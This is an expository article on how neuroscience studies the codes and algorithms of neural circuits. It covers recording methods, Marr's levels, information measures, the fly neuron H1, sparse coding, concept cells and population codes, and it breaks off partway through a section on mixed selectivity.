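# How far neuroscience understands the algorithms and codes of neural circuits

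## What it means to understand a neural circuit

A neural circuit is a group of connected nerve cells that does a particular job for an animal, such as holding the gaze steady or working out where a sound came from. Neuroscientists try to work out a circuit's code, which is how the activity of its cells relates to the world and the body, and its algorithm, which is the series of steps that turns its inputs into outputs. They can now record from thousands of cells at once, switch chosen cells on or off and, in small animals, map every connection. This work has produced an account of the algorithm that most specialists accept for a handful of circuits, but not for most of the brain, and specialists disagree about why.

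### Neurons and how to record them

The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals. A neuron holds a small voltage across its outer membrane. If its inputs push that voltage past a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels along a fibre to the neuron's synapses, which are its junctions with other neurons. There it usually releases a chemical that shifts the voltage of the receiving cell, either bringing it closer to its threshold (excitation) or keeping it away (inhibition). A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so whatever it signals must lie in when and how often it fires. Some neurons, including many in the retina, use smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes. Synapses also change in strength with experience, and most neuroscientists think this is the main way animals learn.

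The most direct way to observe spikes is to put an electrode, a fine wire or silicon probe, next to the cells. It records the time of each spike to a fraction of a millisecond, and software assigns the spikes to individual neurons by their shape. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Computational neuroscience*, credit one probe, the Neuropixel, with taking the field from recording one neuron at a time to recording tens of thousands across several brain regions. Experimenters reach that number by pooling many probes and sessions. But an electrode picks up only nearby cells and misses quiet neurons, and the voltage trace rarely shows what type of cell produced a spike or where that cell's fibres lead.

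Calcium imaging can follow thousands of neurons at once and show exactly where each one sits, but it loses some precision in time. Calcium flows into a neuron when it spikes, so experimenters give the cells a protein that glows more brightly when it binds calcium, and film them through a microscope. The glow takes tens of milliseconds to rise and often several hundred to fade, which blurs rapid spikes together and can hide single ones. Ordinary microscopes also reach less than a millimetre or so into the tissue.

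Both methods usually require surgery, so most work on healthy people relies on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood. It usually measures cubes two or three millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the blood takes about five seconds to respond fully. As Wang and colleagues point out, the signal mainly reflects demand for energy. Researchers cannot use it to separate signals coming in from the senses from signals coming back down from higher brain areas, and they may occasionally confuse excitation with inhibition.

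### Three levels, and a device that counts clicks

A perfect recording of every spike would show when each neuron fired, but not what the circuit does or how it does it. Neuroscientists usually describe what is missing in terms from the vision researcher David Marr, whose 1982 book *Vision* distinguished three levels of description. The computational level states what problem a system solves and why, the algorithmic level gives the rules by which it solves the problem, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out the rules. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, 2017) uses Marr's example of a bird. The problem is to fly, the rule is to flap the wings, and the feathers are part of the implementation. Someone who studied only feathers would be unlikely to work out that birds flap their wings to fly. One level also doesn't determine the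 others, since bats fly without feathers and birds can fly without flapping.

Different algorithms can solve the same problem. Suppose a device receives a train of clicks, some from the left and some from the right, and at the end reports which side had more. One design keeps a single number *d* that starts at zero, rises by one with each right click and falls by one with each left click. The device reports "right" if *d* ends above zero and "left" if it ends below. Another design keeps two separate counts, *L* and *R*, and compares them only at the end. Both designs give the same answer to every possible train because *d* always equals *R* − *L*.

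Recordings can distinguish a circuit that stores the running difference between right and left clicks from one that stores two separate counts, but only if the experimenter chooses the right inputs. For example, one train could have three right clicks and one left, and another twelve right and ten left. The running difference ends at +2 for both, but the two counts end higher after the second train. The test is whether the stored quantities change with the total number of clicks when the difference stays the same. Finding a signal for the difference does little to distinguish the two circuits, because an experimenter can calculate *R* − *L* from two counts as easily as read it from one store.

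Interfering with the device gives a different answer. Suppose an experimenter plays five clicks from each side, wipes a store, then plays three more clicks on the left and one on the right. The correct report is "left", because the totals are eight left and six right. Wiping the running difference doesn't change the report, because the difference was already zero. Wiping the left count leaves three left clicks against six right, so the device reports "right".

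Real neurons make the two algorithms harder to tell apart. A firing rate cannot fall below zero, so a circuit that keeps a running difference might split it between two pools of neurons, one active when the right is ahead and one when the left is. In a casual recording, these pools look like two counters. But a right click lowers the activity of the "left" pool when the left is ahead, whereas a true left counter would not respond to right clicks. Physical limits can also make the two algorithms produce different behaviour. If no store can hold more than ten, a device that keeps two counts cannot tell fourteen clicks from eleven, but one that keeps a running difference can, as long as neither side ever gets more than ten ahead.

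Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, describe a similar case in small artificial neural networks, from work by Jarvis and colleagues. The networks had to sort four points into two classes. Two coordinates of each point followed the "exclusive or" rule (a point belongs to one class if exactly one of the two is on), so no single straight line could separate the classes using those coordinates alone. A third coordinate indicated the class directly, with an adjustable gap between its values for the two classes. When the gap was large, the networks relied on this coordinate and represented the four points with two internal neurons. When it was small, they used a separate neuron for each point. The responses of single neurons therefore showed which method a network had learned.

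Whittington and Dorrell conclude from this that implementation can narrow down the algorithm as well as carry it out. They compare the brain with a computer, where the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but doesn't limit which programs can run, whereas finite memory does. They guess that only a few biological details limit the algorithm in this way, including the energy that spikes use and the fact that firing rates cannot be negative, but they admit this is far from proven.

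### Correlation, information and use

Reports of neural activity tend to run together three claims. To say that activity *correlates* with a variable is to say that over many trials the two change together. To say that it *carries information* about the variable is to say how much an observer would learn from the activity on a single occasion. Information theory puts this in bits, as a drop in uncertainty:

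*I*(*S*; *R*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *R*)

Here *S* is the stimulus, *R* the response, *H*(*S*) the uncertainty about the stimulus beforehand and *H*(*S* | *R*) the uncertainty that remains once the observer has seen the response. If left and right are equally likely, *H*(*S*) is one bit. A neuron that either fires or stays silent, and whose response indicates the correct side three times in four for both left and right, carries about 0.19 bits. The circuit *uses* the information if other neurons respond to this activity in a way that makes the animal's behaviour depend on the variable. This is a causal claim, which neither correlation nor information establishes, and experimenters have found information in the brain that animals seem not to use. "Encode" makes a weaker claim, that activity varies systematically with a variable, whether or not the brain uses that variation.

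Brette (2018), in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, argued that talk of codes invites confusion because it describes the experimenter's position rather than the brain's. The experimenter picks the stimulus and measures the spikes, and so knows both, whereas the brain has only the spikes. The relation between a spike count and a stimulus also depends on details of the experiment that the count does not include. For instance, a visual neuron's firing rate may vary with the tilt of a bar, but it also varies with contrast, so the tilt can be inferred from the rate only if the contrast is already known. Brette also objected that the coding metaphor arranges causes in a line from stimulus to code to reader to action, while real neurons act on one another in loops, and on a world that acts back on them. In a blog post, *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*, he wrote that, empirically,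 saying a neuron codes for orientation means only that its firing rate varies with orientation.

The journal ran 27 commentaries on Brette's article. *Codes, Functions, and Causes* (Barack and Jaegle, 2019) replied that biologists assign functions to parts of organisms all the time (the heart circulates blood) and that a description in terms of encoding and decoding can hold between each pair of elements even when the whole system forms a loop. It added that engineers routinely approximate continuous systems with loops as chains of discrete steps. Brette's response to the commentators, *Neural coding* (2019), gave the example of three gears, each meshed with the other two. Any two could turn without the third, but all three together cannot move, and studying them in pairs does not explain why.

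Two other commentators, Jones and Kording, wanted experimenters to back up correlation with intervention. Brette thought this was not enough either, and gave the example of a car park with ten spaces for twelve employees. Those who arrive early find a space, and anyone who decides to come earlier will find one too. An experimenter would therefore conclude from both observation and intervention that arrival time is the cause. Yet if everybody came earlier, two people would still have nowhere to park.

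De-Wit and colleagues agreed with much of the complaint and proposed asking what the brain, rather than the experimenter, could decode. Brette objected that "decode" is then a metaphor again, since a brain does not translate its activity back into stimulus parameters. Reeke (2019) went further than Brette and denied that there are algorithms in the brain at all, but by "algorithms" he meant sequences of predefined operations that do not depend on what the signals mean. His objection does not rule out algorithms in the broader sense of steps that operate on internal quantities.

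Brette seems right that the step from "varies with" to "is read as" needs its own argument. In one of his examples, heart cells fire faster when an animal runs faster, so a decoder could estimate running speed from them, but nobody concludes that their purpose is to report speed. It is less clear that neuroscientists must give up the coding vocabulary. It does no harm when used in the weak sense, and experiments can address whether a circuit uses a signal.

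### Four tests of an algorithmic account

The car park example is a good reason not to rely on any single kind of evidence. An account of a circuit's algorithm should do all of the following:

1. It predicts responses to new inputs, ones that played no part in building the account. Wang and colleagues likewise judge a model partly by its novel, testable predictions. For the click device, an account fitted to short trains should also hold for long ones.
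2. It predicts the effects of perturbations, meaning experimental changes to the activity itself. "Damage here impairs the task" is a weak prediction. "Wiping this store after five clicks from each side changes nothing" is a strong one.
3. It names the intermediate quantities and the steps between them. Krakauer and colleagues observe that someone can know exactly which cells trigger a behaviour and still fall far short of the rules needed to program a robot to do it.
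4. It holds across individuals. The same behaviour can arise from circuits with different parts, so the account need not match neuron for neuron, but the quantities and steps should recur. If they do not, the account describes one animal.

Few accounts pass all four, and many published results bear on only one of them.

### What is missing

One response is to collect more and better data. The US BRAIN Initiative, which began in 2013, had seven priorities, most of which concerned technology, according to Wang and colleagues. They stress the fifth, theory and modelling, because brain areas are connected in so many loops that silencing one may disturb many others in ways we cannot predict by intuition. *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* (2026), a paper on the search for the physical traces of memories, says that gathering data typically comes at the expense of theory, and mentions suggestions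 to pause experiments until theory catches up.

Krakauer and colleagues think neuroscience most lacks careful study of behaviour. They note that biologists have had the roundworm's complete wiring for decades but still cannot say how it produces the worm's behaviour, and that applying several neuroscience methods to a simple microprocessor did not reveal how it works. They particularly criticise sentences of the form "circuit X is involved in behaviour Y", which restate a causal finding as if it were an explanation. They also criticise how researchers interpreted mirror neurons, cells in the monkey's premotor cortex that fire both when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another do so. Researchers took this firing to mean that the monkey understands the other's intention, without an independent behavioural test that it understood anything.

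Their best example of the alternative is the slowness of movement in Parkinson's disease. Loss of dopamine, a chemical messenger, causes the slowness, and medication that raises dopamine partly and temporarily reverses it, but neither fact explains why patients move slowly. Behavioural experiments by Mazzoni and colleagues suggested that patients have less implicit motivation to move fast, because they weigh effort against accuracy differently. That gave later experimenters something specific to look for in mice. They found cells in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, whose activity followed the vigour of movement. Suppressing those cells with light made movement less vigorous.

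According to the Association for Psychological Science's *If Neuroscience Needs Behavior, What Does Behavioral Science Need?*, most psychologists probably found the argument that neuroscience needs behavior obvious, while neuroscientists began debating it at once. György Buzsáki takes nearly the opposite view in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*. He objects that researchers inherit terms from philosophy and then look for their counterparts in the brain, when they should start from brain mechanisms and build their vocabulary from those. A published reply, *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, rejects the idea that brain mechanisms should come first.

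The Parkinson's case supports Krakauer and colleagues, since behavioural work identified the quantity that researchers then found in the recordings. But they go too far if they mean that behaviour must generally be studied first. No behavioural experiment could distinguish the two click devices within their limits, because they behave identically there. Whittington and Dorrell list cases in which the responses of single neurons gave researchers clues to the algorithm. Some problems are hard for both approaches. In vision, for example, Whittington and Dorrell concede that researchers do not know the algorithm and often cannot even say what the task is.

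## Recording single neurons: what spikes encode

The oldest way to find out what a neuron encodes is to put an electrode beside it, present one stimulus after another and see which ones change its firing. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel did this in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. They anaesthetised forty cats, projected patterns of white light onto a screen in front of each one, and recorded from one cell after another as they pushed a tungsten electrode through the tissue.

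### Tuning curves and receptive fields

A cell's receptive field is the region of the retina, or of the visual field, where light can change the cell's firing. To map one, an experimenter flashes a small spot of light at many positions. A position is excitatory if the cell fires more when the light comes on. It is inhibitory if the light suppresses firing and the cell fires when the light goes off. In the retina these maps are round, with a central disc of one type and a ring of the other. Hubel and Wiesel found no cortical cells with round maps. They called 233 of the 303 cells "simple". In these cells, the excitatory and inhibitory regions lay side by side with straight boundaries between them, often as a narrow excitatory strip with an inhibitory region on each side.

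The best stationary stimulus for a cell with an excitatory strip was a slit of light that just covered the strip. Turning the slit by five to ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it, because the slit then missed part of the strip and fell partly on the inhibitory flanks. Light over the whole field had almost no effect, because excitation and inhibition nearly cancelled.

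A tuning curve summarises this kind of selectivity. The experimenter might show a bar at twelve orientations, twenty times each in random order, count the spikes in a fixed window after each bar appears, and plot the average count against orientation. The peak marks the cell's preferred orientation. Averaging hides how much the count varies from one showing to the next, and the curve covers only the variable the experimenter changed. Many cells in higher areas respond to combinations of variables (mixed selectivity), so a cell's curve for one variable can look quite different when another variable changes.

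The other 70 cells, which Hubel and Wiesel called "complex", did not fit their maps. One did not respond to round spots of any size but responded to a narrow horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field three degrees across. Complex cells were as selective for orientation as simple cells, but nobody could have predicted this from their responses to flashed spots. The counts of the two groups are uncertain because Hubel and Wiesel studied half of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, and warned that some might have shown complex properties on closer study.

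### From a map to a prediction

For simple cells, Hubel and Wiesel could usually predict from the map roughly how the cell would respond to any shape. The linear-nonlinear model turns this into a calculation. Each point *i* in the visual field has a brightness *x*ᵢ and a weight *w*ᵢ, positive in excitatory regions and negative in inhibitory ones. The model adds up brightness times weight and passes the total through a fixed function *f*, which stops the rate from falling below zero:

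*r* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …)

Suppose a cell has a central strip with weight +2 and two flanks with weight −1 each, and fires ten spikes per second for each unit of the weighted total of light when that total is positive. A slit of light that covers only the strip gives a total of 2, so the model predicts 20 spikes per second. Light over all three regions gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, so it predicts no spikes. If the slit is tilted so that half of it falls on the strip and a quarter on each flank, the total is 0.5 and the model predicts 5 spikes per second. To predict firing over time, modellers also give weights to the brightness at each recent moment. The simplest versions then generate spikes at random at the predicted rate, each independent of the others.

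To find the weights, experimenters usually show rapid random flicker and average the frames that came just before a spike. Points that don't affect the cell average out to grey, and points that do stand out as bright or dark. *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor* (2025) notes that this recovers the full receptive field only if the neuron is linear. If a complex cell fires equally to a bright bar and a dark bar in the same place, the two cancel in the average and the cell seems to have no receptive field. The usual remedy is to run the stimulus through two filters, square both outputs and add them, so that bright and dark bars have the same effect.

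### Measuring a response in bits

A tuning curve shows that firing varies with a stimulus, but not how much an observer could learn from a single response. Mutual information, *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *R*), measures this. Suppose two stimuli are equally likely and a neuron indicates the right one 90 per cent of the time, whichever it is. The uncertainty beforehand is one bit. After the response, the observer is left with odds of nine to one, and the remaining uncertainty is

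*H*(*S* | *R*) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

The neuron therefore carries about 0.53 bits. A neuron whose signal was wrong 90 per cent of the time would carry just as much, since the observer could reverse the signal.

Two responses together can carry less information than the sum of what each carries alone, which is called redundancy, or more, which is called synergy. If two such neurons make their errors independently, they are redundant. Together they carry about 0.74 bits, well below twice the 0.53 bits each carries alone, because much of what the second neuron indicates is already known from the first.

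### A motion-sensitive neuron in the fly

The most thorough measurements of this kind come from H1, a neuron in the blowfly that responds to horizontal motion across the whole visual field. It fires faster for motion in one direction and slower for motion in the other. Flies have only a handful of these neurons and use them to steer. An experimenter can record from H1 for many hours.

In *Reading a Neural Code*, Bialek, Rieke and colleagues tried to work backwards from the spikes to the motion. They showed a fly a pattern that jerked from side to side at random, then looked for a fixed waveform that best matched the pattern's velocity when a copy was placed at the time of every spike and the copies were summed. This linear decoder tracked the velocity well, including in stretches of the recording they hadn't used to fit it. With a second of data, an observer of the spikes could judge a slow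 wobble of the pattern to about 0.01 degrees, more than a hundred times finer than the spacing of the fly's light receptors.

The decoder had to be set up in advance to look for velocity. Strong, Koberle and colleagues avoided that assumption in *Entropy and Information in Neural Spike Trains*. They cut the spike train into 3-millisecond bins and treated each run of bins as a "word" of spikes and gaps. The variety of words over a long, changing stimulus gave the total entropy, 157 bits per second. They then replayed the same stretch of motion many times and measured how much the words at each moment still varied. Subtracting this variation, which is noise, left 78 bits of information per second, or about 1.8 bits per spike.

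The main difficulty is collecting enough data. There are roughly 200,000 common words lasting a tenth of a second, and Strong and colleagues calculated that seeing each one even once would take more than three hours. Too few samples make the entropy estimate too low. To address this, they checked how their estimates changed with the amount of data and calculated a lower bound on the entropy from how often the same word occurred twice. The two methods agreed to within 10 to 15 per cent until the words became too long to sample.

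How consistently H1 fires depends heavily on what the fly sees. In *Reproducibility and variability in neural spike trains* (1997), motion at constant speed produced irregular firing, with a spike-count variance about as large as the mean. Motion that changed over time produced spike trains that varied much less between repeats and carried more than twice the information they would have with the variability seen at constant speed. Neurons in slices of rat cortex behave similarly, firing imprecisely under a steady current and to within a millisecond under a fluctuating one.

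Spike timing also becomes less precise in dim light. In *Timing and Counting Precision in the Blowfly Visual System*, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Bialek report that the spread in the time of one particular spike grew from 1.4 milliseconds in the brightest conditions to 7.1 as the light dimmed. At the lowest light level, the spike's timing was too scattered to form a clear peak. Much of the apparent noise in H1 therefore probably comes from the light receptors. They also asked how well an observer could tell a motion step of 0.24 degrees from one of 0.36 degrees using only the first spike. Larger steps tend to bring an earlier spike, and guessing "large" whenever the spike came within 32 milliseconds was right 65 per cent of the time. The second spike added substantially more. Over the few milliseconds in which evidence built up fastest, H1 came within a factor of two of an ideal motion detector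 limited only by noise in the receptors.

### Rate codes and timing codes

A rate code carries information in the number of spikes a neuron fires in a window of time, and a timing code also uses exactly when they occur. The earliest recordings, by Edgar Adrian in the 1920s, showed that a steady stimulus produces a steady firing rate, and that the rate rises with the stimulus's strength. Most models of the brain still use rates. Whittington and Dorrell treat spike timing as an exception that models can usually leave out.

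Bialek and colleagues thought the fly could not rely on H1's firing rate. A firing rate is an average over many repeats or many identical cells, and a fly has neither. It can correct its course within about 30 milliseconds, and in that time H1 fires at most a few spikes. Estimating the rate from so few spikes would be at least as hard as estimating the motion.

One problem with the debate is that a rate that changes every millisecond is hard to distinguish from a timing code. *Thinking about the brain* points out that information "carried by rate modulations" is really the information carried by single spikes. If *r*(*t*) is the rate at time *t*, averaged over repeats of the same stimulus, and *r̄* is its mean over time, then each spike carries on average

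*I* = average over time of (*r*(*t*)/*r̄*) log₂(*r*(*t*)/*r̄*)

A neuron that fires only a quarter of the time, at four times its mean rate, carries two bits per spike by this formula. In *Symbols and synergy in a neural code*, Brenner, Strong and colleagues found that patterns of spikes in H1 carry information beyond what the formula measures. Single spikes carried about 1.5 bits each, which would give 56 bits per second if each spike contributed independently, but the whole train carried 75. The extra information came from pairs of spikes close together, which carried up to 130 per cent more than the two spikes would separately.

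Critics could object that these stimuli changed faster than anything a fly meets in nature, and groups working on H1 argued about this for years. *Real time encoding of motion* sets out one side of a dispute with Warzecha and Egelhaaf over coding under natural conditions. In *Neural coding of a natural stimulus ensemble*, Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues answered the objection by fixing a fly to a motor outdoors and turning it along paths modelled on real flights, at half speed. Almost all the motion was slower than 30 cycles per second, yet the information they could extract from the spikes doubled as they refined the time resolution from 25 milliseconds to 0.2. Nearly a third of that information appeared only at resolutions below 2 milliseconds. The interval between two spikes indicated the shape of the recent motion, and their absolute timing indicated when the motion had reversed.

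This is good evidence that fine timing carries information, but not that flies use it, because nobody in these experiments jittered the spikes inside a flying fly to see whether it steered worse. Bialek and colleagues found that their reconstruction got only slightly worse when they shifted spikes at random by several milliseconds, so velocity can be estimated without most of the fine detail. The clearest evidence for codes finer than a millisecond comes from hearing and from the electric sense of some fish, where the stimulus changes that fast. In the monkey's visual cortex, Strong and colleagues found about 2 bits per spike at 5 milliseconds in one small set of recordings, which suggests that results like H1's are not peculiar to insects.

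### Efficient and sparse coding

Horace Barlow proposed in 1961 that early sensory neurons are tuned to remove redundancy from their inputs. Neighbouring points in a natural scene usually have similar brightness, so a retina that signalled the brightness of each point separately would waste much of its capacity on repetition. A round receptive field with opposing centre and ring is more efficient because it signals how each point differs from its surroundings. The theory also predicts that the ring should weaken in dim light, when averaging over neighbours helps more than subtracting them, and recordings from the retina broadly support this prediction.

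H1 also seems to remove redundancy over time. Nemenman and colleagues' outdoor stimulus had a correlation time of about 60 milliseconds, but stretches of the response only 30 milliseconds apart carried nearly independent information. Whittington and Dorrell instead describe efficient coding as representing variables with the least energy. The two versions can conflict, since a neuron may be able to carry more information by firing more, which uses more energy.

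Removing redundancy explains the retina better than the cortex. V1 has far more neurons than incoming fibres, so a shortage of channels can't be the main constraint there. Bruno Olshausen and David Field suggested in 1996 that V1 instead aims for a sparse code, in which only a few of many neurons are active for any one image. Their model describes a small patch of an image as a sum of features φᵢ, each multiplied by the activity *a*ᵢ of one model neuron, and minimises

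*E* = Σₓ [*I*(*x*) − Σᵢ *a*ᵢφᵢ(*x*)]² + λ Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ)

Here *I*(*x*) is the brightness of the patch at point *x*. The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding the patch, and the right-hand term is a penalty for activity, weighted by λ. The penalty *S* might be the absolute value of *a*ᵢ. One neuron at 2 then gives a total *S* of 2, while two neurons at 1.41 have the same sum of squares but give a total of about 2.83, so the penalty favours concentrating activity in few neurons. For each patch, the model finds the activities that minimise *E*, then adjusts the features slightly to reduce *E* further. It repeats this over many thousands of patches from photographs of nature.

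The model learned small, oriented stripes, much like the receptive fields of simple cells, using only the images and a general preference for sparseness. But Bell and Sejnowski got similar features a year later by making the outputs as statistically independent as possible, so more than one objective can explain the shape of these fields. The original model also didn't produce the blob-like fields that Dario Ringach found in many monkey simple cells in 2002, and it would need a further stage to account for complex cells.

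A more direct test went against the theory. If V1 learned to be sparse, its activity should become sparser with visual experience, but Berkes, White and Fiser reported in 2009 that it became less sparse in ferrets. Even if sparseness were the right objective, it would describe what V1 achieves but not the steps it takes, and it wouldn't explain how the rest of the brain uses the result.

### Which stimuli, and how much they explain

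All these methods depend on which stimuli the experimenter thinks to try. Hubel and Wiesel began with circular spots, and the cortical cells did not respond. According to *The life of the cortical column*, they had been recording from one cell for hours in 1958 when they inserted a slide with a black dot into their instrument and the cell fired rapidly. It was responding to the faint moving shadow of the slide's edge rather than to the dot. Without that accident, they might have continued with spots for some time.

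Bars may not be the best stimuli either. Walker and colleagues (2019) trained an artificial network to predict the responses of neurons in mouse V1, used it to design the image that should excite each neuron most, and showed those images to the mice. The images, many of which contained corners and checkerboards, excited the neurons more than the best-fitting striped patches did. A tuning curve for orientation still correctly describes such a neuron, but the neuron's function may not be to signal orientation. Researchers who measured tuning curves for a microprocessor's transistors had the same problem.

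A stricter test is how much of the response to natural images a model can predict. In 2005, Olshausen and Field estimated that standard models explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the responses of the cells studied. Electrodes favour active cells that respond to simple stimuli, so the researchers estimated that the studied cells represented perhaps 40 per cent of V1. Multiplying these rough estimates, they concluded that the field could account for about 15 per cent of what V1 does.

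Models have improved since then. Cadena and colleagues (2019) compared several on neurons in monkey V1, counting only the variance in responses that repeats when the same image is shown again. Deep networks explained about half of it, and a linear-nonlinear model less than a fifth. In 2025, Eric Wang, Fahey and colleagues trained a network on recordings from several mice watching natural videos, and it also predicted responses to kinds of stimuli it wasn't trained on, such as moving dots. This partly meets the requirement that an account hold for new inputs. But predicting responses doesn't identify intermediate quantities or steps, because the network that makes the predictions also needs explaining. Recordings sometimes help more when a theory already specifies the quantity to look for, as with dopamine neurons and learning from reward.

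### Concept cells

The most selective neurons on record were found in people. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in patients with severe epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures. Quian Quiroga and colleagues (2005) showed eight such patients pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects while recording from the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming memories. One unit responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other faces. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now call these concept cells because they seem to respond to the person rather than to any visual feature.

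A great many neurons very likely respond to each concept, rather than just one. The medial temporal lobe contains hundreds of millions of neurons, and the electrodes picked up about a thousand units across all eight patients. If only one neuron in each brain responded to Aniston, the electrodes would almost certainly have missed it.

Each cell also probably responds to more than one thing. Each patient saw about a hundred pictures. Waydo and colleagues (2006) estimated from such data that a typical cell responds to about 0.5 per cent of stimuli, or 50 to 150 of the perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 things an adult can recognise. If shown a hundred random pictures, such a cell would respond to none of them about 61 per cent of the time, to exactly one about 30 per cent, and to more than one about 9 per cent. More than three quarters of the cells that responded at all would therefore appear to respond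 to only one thing.

When the researchers tested the Aniston unit again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The estimate has its own biases. The researchers chose many of the pictures because the patients knew the people in them, which makes responses more likely, and they could count only cells that fired often enough to be noticed.

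## Recording many neurons at once: how populations represent information

Most neurons are far less selective than concept cells. In the part of the monkey's motor cortex that controls the arm, a typical neuron fires for reaches across a wide range of directions, so its firing alone isn't enough to tell where the hand will go. *Neuronal population coding of movement direction* (Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner, 1986) showed that an experimenter can recover the direction by combining the firing of many such neurons. This is the standard example of a population code, a representation that many neurons carry jointly.

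### The population vector

In the population vector method, each neuron has a preferred direction, the reach direction for which it fires most. For a given reach, the experimenter draws an arrow for each neuron along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in the neuron's firing rate. If the rate falls, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of the arrows, called the population vector, pointed close to the direction in which the monkey moved its arm.

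Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and each fires at 20 + 10 cos θ spikes per second, where θ is the angle between the reach and the neuron's preferred direction. For a reach 30 degrees above rightward, their rates differ from the baseline of 20 by +8.7, +5, −8.7 and −5. Each neuron contributes an arrow as long as its change in rate, which points in its preferred direction if the rate rises and the opposite way if it falls. The right- and left-preferring neurons therefore each add 8.7 to the right, and the other two each add 5 upwards. The total is 17.3 to the right and 10 up, which is 30 degrees above rightward.

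*Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets* (Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz, 1988), a follow-up with 475 neurons, described how the same code could specify reaches in three dimensions. The method depends on an even spread of preferred directions. If a second neuron in the example also prefers right, the total becomes 26 to the right and 10 up, and the vector points only 21 degrees above rightward. Later decoders, including those in speech prostheses, fit their weights to the data instead.

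Experimenters calculate the population vector after measuring each neuron's preferred direction. It shows that the population's activity carries information about the direction of a reach, but not that any part of the brain does the same calculation. It also doesn't show that motor cortex mainly represents direction, because a neuron that drives a muscle would also fire more for reaches in directions where that muscle pulls harder.

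### When averaging stops helping

Neurons are noisy, and the simplest reason to use many of them is that their errors average out. Averaging works less well when the neurons share errors. The review *Neural population coding* distinguishes two kinds of correlation between a pair of neurons. Signal correlation is the similarity of their tuning, and noise correlation is the tendency of their responses to rise and fall together across repeats of the same stimulus.

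Suppose *N* neurons have the same tuning, each has a noise variance of 1, and every pair has noise correlation *c*. The variance of their average is

(1 − *c*)/*N* + *c*

Adding neurons shrinks only the left-hand term. If *c* is 0.1, the variance is 0.19 with ten neurons, 0.109 with a hundred, and still slightly more than 0.1 with a million. Ten independent neurons would give exactly 0.1. Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome measured correlations of about this size in the monkey's visual cortex in 1994, and for some years many neuroscientists thought that pooling more than a hundred or so neurons was nearly pointless.

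But neurons in a real population have different tuning, so averaging their rates is wrong. If one neuron fires more as a bar tilts to the right and another fires less, an observer should subtract one rate from the other, which cancels any noise they share. If each rate has a variance of 1, a noise correlation of 0.1 helps here by lowering the variance of the difference from 2 to 1.8.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, worked out which correlations limit the information in a large population. They called these differential correlations. For each pair of neurons, they are proportional to the product of the slopes of the two tuning curves. This noise shifts the activity of the whole population exactly as a small change in the stimulus would. If a bar is at 45 degrees and the noise produces the pattern that normally goes with 46, no observer can detect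 the error from these neurons, however many neurons there are.

*Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* gives the resulting formula. If *I*₀ is the information without differential correlations and ε is their strength, the population carries

*I* = *I*₀ / (1 + ε*I*₀)

which can never exceed 1/ε. Information here means linear Fisher information, the inverse of the variance of the best unbiased linear estimate, and so differs from the bits of mutual information. Suppose each neuron adds 0.1 to *I*₀, with angles in degrees, and ε is 0.01. A hundred neurons then allow a typical error of 0.33 degrees, and 10,000 allow 0.105. Without the differential correlations, 10,000 neurons would reach 0.03, but with them no number can do better than 0.1. The same paper points out that the 2014 proof covered only certain patterns of noise. It shows that the claim does hold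 for samples of different sizes from one fixed population, which is what experimenters record.

There is good reason to expect this kind of noise, because cortical neurons receive their input from a smaller population and inherit its noise along with its signal (*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*). The fly's H1 neuron, which inherits noise from the light receptors, is a simple example. This noise is hard to measure because differential correlations are probably tiny and hidden among larger, harmless ones. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* therefore looked for their effect on total information. The study recorded hundreds of V1 neurons in awake mice viewing moving gratings, and found that information about direction grew more slowly than the number of neurons. It estimated by extrapolation that tens of thousands of neurons,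 a small part of V1, would carry 95 per cent of that information.

That limit may have little effect on mouse behaviour. Stringer and colleagues (2021) decoded the orientation of gratings from up to 50,000 V1 neurons to within about a third of a degree, roughly a hundred times finer than mice manage in behavioural tests. Either later stages of processing lose most of the information or the tests underestimate the mice's acuity.

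### Mixed selectivity

A population also allows computations that separately tuned neurons do not. One example is the exclusive-or rule discussed earlier, applied here to two conditions *a* and *b* that are each 0 or 1. A downstream neuron should fire if exactly one of them is 1. This neuron, called a linear readout, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold *T*.

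Suppose one input neuron signals *a* and another signals *b*, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. The readout must fire for *a* alone and for *b* alone, so both weights must exceed *T*. It must stay silent when neither is on, so *T* cannot be negative. The sum *w*₁ + *w*₂ is therefore also greater than *T*, and the readout breaks the rule by firing when both are on. Adding a third neuron that fires only when both are on solves the problem. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the total is 1 when exactly one condition holds and 0 otherwise, so any threshold between 0 and 1 works. A third neuron that signaled *a* + *b* would not help, because the readout could already compute that sum.

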